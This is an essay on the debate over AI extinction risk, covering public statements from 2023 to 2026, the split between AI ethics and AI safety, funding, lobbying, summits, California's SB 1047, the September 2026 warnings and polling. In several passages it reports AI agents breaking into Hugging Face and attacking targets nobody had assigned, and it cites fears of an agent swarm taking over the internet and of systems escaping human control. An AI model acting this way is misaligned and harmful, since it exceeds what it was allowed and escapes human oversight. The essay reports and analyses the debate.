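Although Bengio and LeCun quarrel in public, both think the usual way of building AI agents from language models is unsafe, and both run organisations that are trying to design something safer. But LeCun's design has objectives and plans how to reach them, while Bengio thinks the danger comes from machines having goals of their own.

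### Four statements, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, scientists and others who were worried about advanced AI signed four prominent public statements.

| Statement | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should step in if they refuse | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk |
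| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell |
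| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to create the means of slowing automated AI research | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies |

The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, which included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes Bengio as saying that he signed because progress had accelerated unexpectedly, and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. Hinton did not sign, but Musk did, although he had registered a new AI company, xAI, that month. No leading laboratory paused, and critics replied that the letter neglected the harm AI was already doing.

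Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement. It was one sentence long because David Krueger, then a researcher at Cambridge, had suggested that more people would agree on that than on a long letter. Horvitz and Selman signed it, 14 years after their panel at Asilomar had played down the risk of a large-scale loss of control. Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the singularity, also signed. The statement proposed no specific action, so Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could all sign it while continuing to train larger models.

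The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 made a much stronger demand, and none of those three chief executives signed it. Its signers included people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Hinton signed this one. His later remark that AI will not stop is compatible with it, since a company can develop better AI for medicine or education without trying to build a superintelligence. Somebody would have to decide, however, which work counts as an attempt to build one.

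Everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) worked for a company that would have to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement says that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. This is the old worry about an intelligence explosion. The statement came out shortly after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), which gives a slightly higher count of signatories than the statement itself, reports that they wanted the option of slowing down later and were not asking for a pause now.

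In 2023 the signatories of the pause letter asked companies to stop voluntarily. Three years later the companies' staff wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow them all down together. Their statement is the best available evidence against LeCun's assurance that people will just not build AI if they can't make it safe.

As with the 2015 letter, a signature is weak evidence of what the signer expects. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that people must coordinate "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote more mildly that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, society should be deliberate about introducing it. The signatories are self-selected and a minority of the many thousands of people these companies employ. The request also requires nothing of their employers for now, since it is addressed to the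 US government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but went further, urging the laboratories to start designing ways to slow down together voluntarily before the government gets involved.

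## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms or serve its speakers?

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a paper by four researchers who, three days later, accused the letter's organisers of distracting people from the harm AI was already doing. Other critics add that the alarm serves the people who raise it by bringing them money, making their products look powerful or keeping competitors out. These charges matter because people must decide whom to believe and what to work on long before anybody can settle whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, though neither charge bears directly on that question.

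### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the pause letter

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and two colleagues asked whether language models had become too big. Timnit Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk debate) led Google's AI ethics team. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it, and she lost her job in the dispute that followed, in December 2020. Google said she had resigned, which she denied. It dismissed Mitchell two months later.

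In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Emily Bender and colleagues compared a language model to a parrot because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without understanding them. They argued that readers find meaning in the output anyway, and so trust it too much. Most of the paper is about who benefits from such models and who is harmed by them. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental damage from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones in their own language, Dhivehi. They also argued that text collected from the internet overrepresents racist and misogynist views, which a model then repeats. They recommended collecting only as much text as somebody can document.

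"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" repeated an outside estimate that designing and training a single translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Google researchers with access to the energy records later put the emissions nearly 90 times lower. The paper's criticism of training data doesn't depend on that estimate.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present". They listed worker exploitation, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.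 They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and the moderators who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

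Gebru and colleagues went too far when they wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. It also warned of misinformation and lost jobs, and they agreed with its proposal to mark synthetic media. But they had a point about its main request, because a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have left every system already in use unchanged.

In an editorial that June, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply from a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss the risk, but it doesn't help decide how much of a limited budget to take from other problems, which was the critics' complaint.

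### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Researchers can test whether people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts differed in subject but not in quality of prose.

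The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the rating for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise may have been chance. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

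In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment repeated the question and showed a rise of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, so a real fall of 0.42 is very unlikely, but a small one is possible.

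Hoes and Gilardi do not seem to have been looking for this answer. Hoes announced the paper in a post that referred to "sci-fi doom". In the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer on the alarmed side quotes the announcement with annoyance, then accepts the finding.

Participants in the experiments came from a commercial panel, read five headlines and answered in the same session, so years of news coverage might have a different effect. A more basic problem is that a person can worry about a second thing without worrying less about the first, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems, and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'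 attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, report that warning of extinction is a poor way to get the public's attention. They say such messages have not produced lasting mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people alarmed about extinction have more to gain from talking about present harms than from drawing attention away from them.

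### Laws and budgets

No experiments have tested how talk of extinction affects institutions, so the evidence comes from cases. Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and shifts politicians' proposals in the same direction. They find little evidence for any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, for example, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one bill aimed at catastrophes. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses.

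Uuk's job at the Future of Life Institute gives him a reason to want this conclusion, and the cases are less decisive than the paper suggests. They show that politicians can attend to both kinds of harm, but nobody knows how many laws on present harms they would have passed if Hinton had stayed at Google and said nothing publicly. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased or abusive text from training data may not reduce the risk of extinction.

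The funding figures support the same conclusion. In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, with an emphasis on rights, workers and democracy. The publicity about extinction had evidently not deterred them, and it may have helped make AI a subject foundations wanted to fund.

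Better evidence of distraction comes from the safety frameworks that frontier AI companies publish, which set out the dangers they test for and the results that would make them hold back a model. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), these frameworks adopted the safety community's idea of catastrophe, which does not include discrimination. Companies do measure bias and often publish the results. But a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon may trigger a company's strictest rules, while one that treats Black applicants unfairly normally doesn't. People can defend this difference because the harms differ in scale and in how easily anyone can undo them, but companies still wrote the safety community's worries into these rules and left out worries about discrimination.

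### Attempts to join the camps

Critics such as Gebru belong to a field usually called AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. People who worry about loss of control mostly call their work AI safety. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that dividing the subject into near-term and long-term problems was a mistake. Methods for explaining the decisions of present systems might help with later systems, and so might the institutions and habits that governments develop in regulating present ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also connects the two, arguing that the political and social damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse.

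In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that makes a system fail. Many others dealt with deliberate attacks on a system or with robots that must explore without breaking anything. They argue that such work continues what engineers have long done for aircraft and medicines, and that equating AI safety with preventing extinction drives away people who would otherwise help.

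Their method partly guaranteed this result, because they searched for papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" and "align" and left out the forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review shows how much work deserves to be called AI safety, but not what people who call themselves AI safety researchers mostly care about. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that the field's own researchers and organisations often talk as if it covered less than preventing harm from AI in general.

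AI safety and AI ethics researchers have mostly worked within their own camps. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two camps. The division is only partial, since half of the researchers with two or more papers had touched on both subjects, at least by the keywords used to sort the papers.

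In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers on AI ethics or AI safety by how they treated the other field, and checked 272 of the classifications themselves. Of the papers, 95 per cent hardly discussed the other field. Only 32 attacked it, and 59 seriously tried to combine the two. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, but less likely to mention it at all.

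In most research, then, the two sides ignore each other rather than quarrel as they do in public. That doesn't fit well with the idea that AI safety drew researchers away from AI ethics, though the two fields may still compete for the same grants and for politicians' attention.

### Who has paid for the alarm

Thiel, Tallinn and a few others kept the subject alive before 2015 with gifts that seldom exceeded a few hundred thousand dollars. The sums then grew, mostly because of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, his wife. (It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.)

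| Year | Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, to add to Musk's research grants | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Russell's new centre at Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI, over three years | $30 million |
| 2019 | A new centre on technology and security policy at Georgetown University in Washington | $55 million |

The OpenAI grant shows how closely connected the people in this field were. It gave a seat on OpenAI's board to Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend SIAI to donors in 2012 but had since changed his mind about AI risk. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She and her brother later co-founded Anthropic.

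The other large sums came from cryptocurrency. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX and an effective altruist, put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022 and gave away more than $100 million through a fund for the long-term future. FTX then collapsed, and a jury convicted him of fraud. The Future of Life Institute's critics usually mention Musk. His foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Politico later reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it far more that year, in coins worth some $665 million on paper.

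The money's effect on the research community is harder to measure. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied that community as ethnographers. Their 2024 paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describes four ways its ideas spread: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. A student might read a forum, get advice from a charity that ranks AI safety among the best careers, win a prize and take a job, all paid for by the same few donors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes from this study a warning about intellectual monoculture in a group that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has great influence on policy for its size. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly complains that researchers who built their own community outside the universities may have lost some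 of academia's strengths along with its problems.

The argument was already complete by 2014, so it was not a product of the donors' money. The donors did decide how many people would make a career of working on it, and people who find an argument convincing are the most likely to apply for such jobs. The number of worried researchers is therefore weak evidence that the worry is correct. To its credit, Open Philanthropy also paid for disagreement. In 2023 it awarded $225,000 in a contest for essays that challenged its views on AI, though as the sponsor it also chose the judges. One of the winners argued that a model was less than 1 per cent likely to become deceptive by default.

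### The alleged descent from eugenics

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argue that both the wish to build AGI and the fear of it descend from eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument as describing two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and relied on controlling reproduction. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. In this account, transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, links the two waves because twentieth-century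 eugenicists developed it.

Parts of this history are right. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky's circle developed on transhumanist mailing lists. Gebru and Torres also maintain that racist attitudes and an obsession with IQ survive in these communities. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to one of those lists in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. *Whose Safety?* builds on this to argue that the humanity AI safety is meant to save does not really include Black people.

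The writer Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label is useful for explaining assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that human minds are nothing unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But people who share these assumptions can still want opposite things. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle, though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that those who delay it will have deaths on their hands. Assumptions shared by the alarmed and their fiercest opponents do not do much to explain the alarm.

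Brennan also thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they have a theory about future generations, while people who don't expect this will put climate change first.

The family tree also has gaps, since Turing, Wiener and Good wrote before any of these movements existed in its modern form. As with the comparison to religion, even a complete tree would prove little, because an idea's history can't show whether a machine will resist being switched off. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, invented much of modern statistics, and Gebru's field uses their methods to detect racial bias. Historians can still tell people where to look for an idea's prejudices, for instance in how its supporters define intelligence or whom they leave out when they speak of humanity.

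Gebru and Torres make one argument that doesn't depend on the history they give. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but a system meant to do anything has no specific use to test against, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They conclude that people should build narrower systems. Yudkowsky or Bengio could accept nearly all of this argument.

### Fear as advertising and as a barrier to rivals

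A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The decision brought the model far more coverage than its abilities would have, and OpenAI released the full version that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers while investing heavily in it.

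A more serious version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. A rich company can easily afford a licence, which may keep a poorer one out. That autumn, Andrew Ng and LeCun accused the large laboratories of using fear of extinction to get rules that would damage their competitors, especially those that give their models away. Andreessen used an old comparison with Prohibition in America, which Baptists supported because they believed drinking was wicked, and which enriched bootleggers because it closed the legal bars. He cast the chief executives who call for AI regulation as the bootleggers.

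The pause letter attracted the same suspicion. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* points out that stopping work on anything beyond GPT-4 would have kept OpenAI from advancing while other companies, many of which employed the letter's signatories, caught up. Musk's new company also stood to gain.

Companies mostly did not welcome regulation when it was proposed, which counts against the claim that they were raising the alarm to obtain it. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was calling for global rules. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared small competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious support, and Musk supported it. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring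 government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

This record counts against regulatory capture as a general explanation for the warnings, at least outside Anthropic, which has kept asking for rules. It fits much better with the idea that the warnings are advertising, since a company that warns of danger in general but fights each particular law gets attention and avoids regulation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries normally play down their dangers, as the tobacco and energy companies did, and that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. They also cite whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to the authorities, which would be odd if the company wanted people to be afraid. But a company can welcome speculation about its future models and still not want its staff to discuss the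 faults of its present ones.

### Who gains from calm

Critics who ask whether warnings of extinction serve the speaker's interests seldom ask the same of those who dismiss the danger, though at least as many of them have a commercial stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and any rule that slows them down costs it money. Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies. LeCun argued that fear of AI threatened the practice of giving models away when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had staked its strategy on that practice. Meta also had plenty of current problems, yet Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wanted attention to go to current problems instead of speculation about the future, which shows that talk of present harms can be convenient too.

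The side that benefits from public calm about AI also has more money behind it. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set up its own committees soon afterwards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposite side.

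University critics also have interests, though smaller ones. Grants, book sales and invitations go to people with a clear position, whether they predict human extinction or criticize those who do. Gebru's institute, DAIR, began in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations that support social justice work. That funding is no more suspect than Open Philanthropy's funding of Russell.

### What people gave up

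One way to tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one is to look at what the speaker risked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who thought OpenAI would not handle AGI responsibly, left the company in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it. His refusal is hard to explain as marketing, because he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He kept them because OpenAI dropped its threat to take them after reporters found out, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused.

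Others who resigned gave up less. Hinton was 75 and well off when he left Google. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 with a public complaint that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, partly over safety, and later became billionaires. None of this makes them insincere, but it means their resignations can't prove their sincerity. Judging the September 2026 resignations also requires knowing what those people gave up and where they went next.

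Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs at one of the world's richest companies over a paper about present harms. Judged by personal sacrifice, they were at least as sincere as anyone who has left a laboratory for fear of extinction. Both sides include people who made sacrifices for their beliefs, and since those beliefs conflict, at least some of those people were wrong about what matters most. Sacrifice is evidence of conviction. It is also evidence about the facts when the person had seen things outsiders had not, such as a company's internal tests, but much weaker evidence when the person's reasons were already public.

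A speaker's motive should count most when nobody can check the claim. Readers can judge Omohundro's argument about the chess robot by its steps, whoever pays him. Hugging Face could have contradicted OpenAI's account of the break-in there. But when a company describes a model it has not released, outsiders have little besides its word, whether it calls the model dangerous or safe.

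## How did politicians and the public enter the debate?

In November 2023, governments first tried to check AI companies' claims about new models for themselves. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited ministers, researchers and company heads to a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to do the testing. Less than three years later, the risk of human extinction had also become an issue for American voters, mostly because people inside the companies had warned of it.

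### From safety to action

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, still focused on safety. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which critics later faulted for leaving out discrimination. After that the emphasis changed. Sunak had called his meeting the AI Safety Summit, but the French government named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote investment in France. JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told the delegates in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". China signed the final declaration, but Britain and the United States declined. A year later India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which was largely about development and access.

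Part of the reason was the change of US president. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term. The hosts also wanted investment, and countries without a frontier AI company had more to gain from discussing access to AI than how to control models others were building.

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report, led by Bengio, that became the nearest thing to an official summary of the evidence. More than 100 independent experts guided the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). They found that current systems showed early signs of some of the abilities a machine would need to escape human control, but not at levels that would make escape possible. They called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

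Both sides can quote that, but it supports neither Yudkowsky's near certainty nor the view that there is nothing to study. It is more cautious than Bengio is in his own statements. It came out in February, five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so its account of what current systems could do was soon out of date.

### California's bill

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, the first serious attempt to address fears of an AI catastrophe in American law. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

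Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047, and the debate over it did not follow party lines. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat and former Speaker of the US House, opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

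Newsom's objection was reasonable but incomplete. A cheap model that runs a power grid may do more harm than an expensive one that writes poems. But the bill's supporters worried about abilities that appear first in the largest models, and a rule based on use would miss a model that does damage before anybody has put it to use. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

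### Five days in September 2026

The warnings that reached the general public came from people who built the models. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

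A departing employee's complaint might have faded in a day or two if Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, had not backed it. He replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him admitting that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

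Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Researchers had long traded numbers like those in the post, informally called "p(doom)", meaning a person's estimated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hinton had said 10 to 20 per cent, and Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Among researchers, a figure like 10 per cent can mean little more than "I am very unsure", but people outside the field took it as an informed estimate from those responsible for safety.

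The claim also changed as people repeated it. Veiga reports that Coxon, too, estimated a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade. In a BBC interview, Coxon spoke of "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" if development did not slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes him as warning that AI could kill everybody by the end of the decade, which would leave about four years rather than ten.

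On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

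He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic would do this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so this needs the government's help.
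3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei had not signed the 2023 pause letter, and he still thought a pause would have made little sense then. His question had always been "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he argued, the models misbehaved in ways researchers could learn from, so an extra year or two would be worth having. Legg had made a similar objection to SIAI years earlier, that safety work needs a concrete design, and Amodei now thought researchers had one. One argument against waiting as long as he did is that the companies were still working out how to slow down when they needed to do it.

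Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The day before, Altman had said that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable and hinted at a pact between the companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The year before, he had opposed compulsory government approval of new models.

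Critics questioned Anthropic's commercial motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion.

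If the warnings were advertising, though, they came at a financial cost. AI stocks fell that week, and OpenAI postponed its own share sale. The companies' other actions give a better reason to doubt them. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, but it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Outside evaluators can do much the same work whether a company invites them or the law requires them, but a company can withdraw its invitation.

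### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration first responded on the day Coxon resigned, when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. On Sunday 13 September Trump played down the need to restrain AI but said there should be some regulation. On Monday he called himself "the Hoax Buster" on his social network and said the hoax was the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared the idea to warnings about climate change. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that he himself was a sufficient guardrail (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

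Trump's tone softened within weeks. He stopped calling the danger imaginary, but he did not accept laws that would bind companies against their will. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. The White House also published an accord on superintelligence. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

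Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a bill that September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the definitions would make existing AI systems illegal. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei published five principles for legislation the same month, including a similar measure, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he called a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

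The Chinese government had also acknowledged the danger. It signed the Bletchley declaration, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping warned a conference that people must keep AI from evading human control. But the government rejected the American companies' appeal. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier*. The government said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook".

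Beijing saw a slowdown as a plan to keep China behind, and it had grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger, and that the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead. At the same time, Anthropic wanted the American government to keep the most advanced chips from China. Trump feared instead that a slowdown would let China catch up. Either could be right, depending on the terms. China gains if only American companies slow down, but the existing gap is likely to last if everybody slows down while the chip controls stay in place.

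Amodei knew the third step was the hardest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of agreement he had in mind. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release, and only then limit how fast AI improves itself. He compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. But nobody can count improvements to a model as simply as inspectors could count missiles. During a Chinese state visit that September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't require anybody to slow down, but it was more than Vinge would have predicted when he wrote that rivals would never restrain themselves.

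### What pollsters asked

In one of the earliest comparable polls, in 2015, Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. This was soon after the headlines about Hawking and Musk, and 44 per cent were very or somewhat worried. When Monmouth asked again in early 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the figure was 55 per cent. That July, YouGov read the one-sentence extinction statement to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, and 70 per cent agreed with it. However, agreeing commits a respondent to nothing, and people tend to agree with statements that are read to them.

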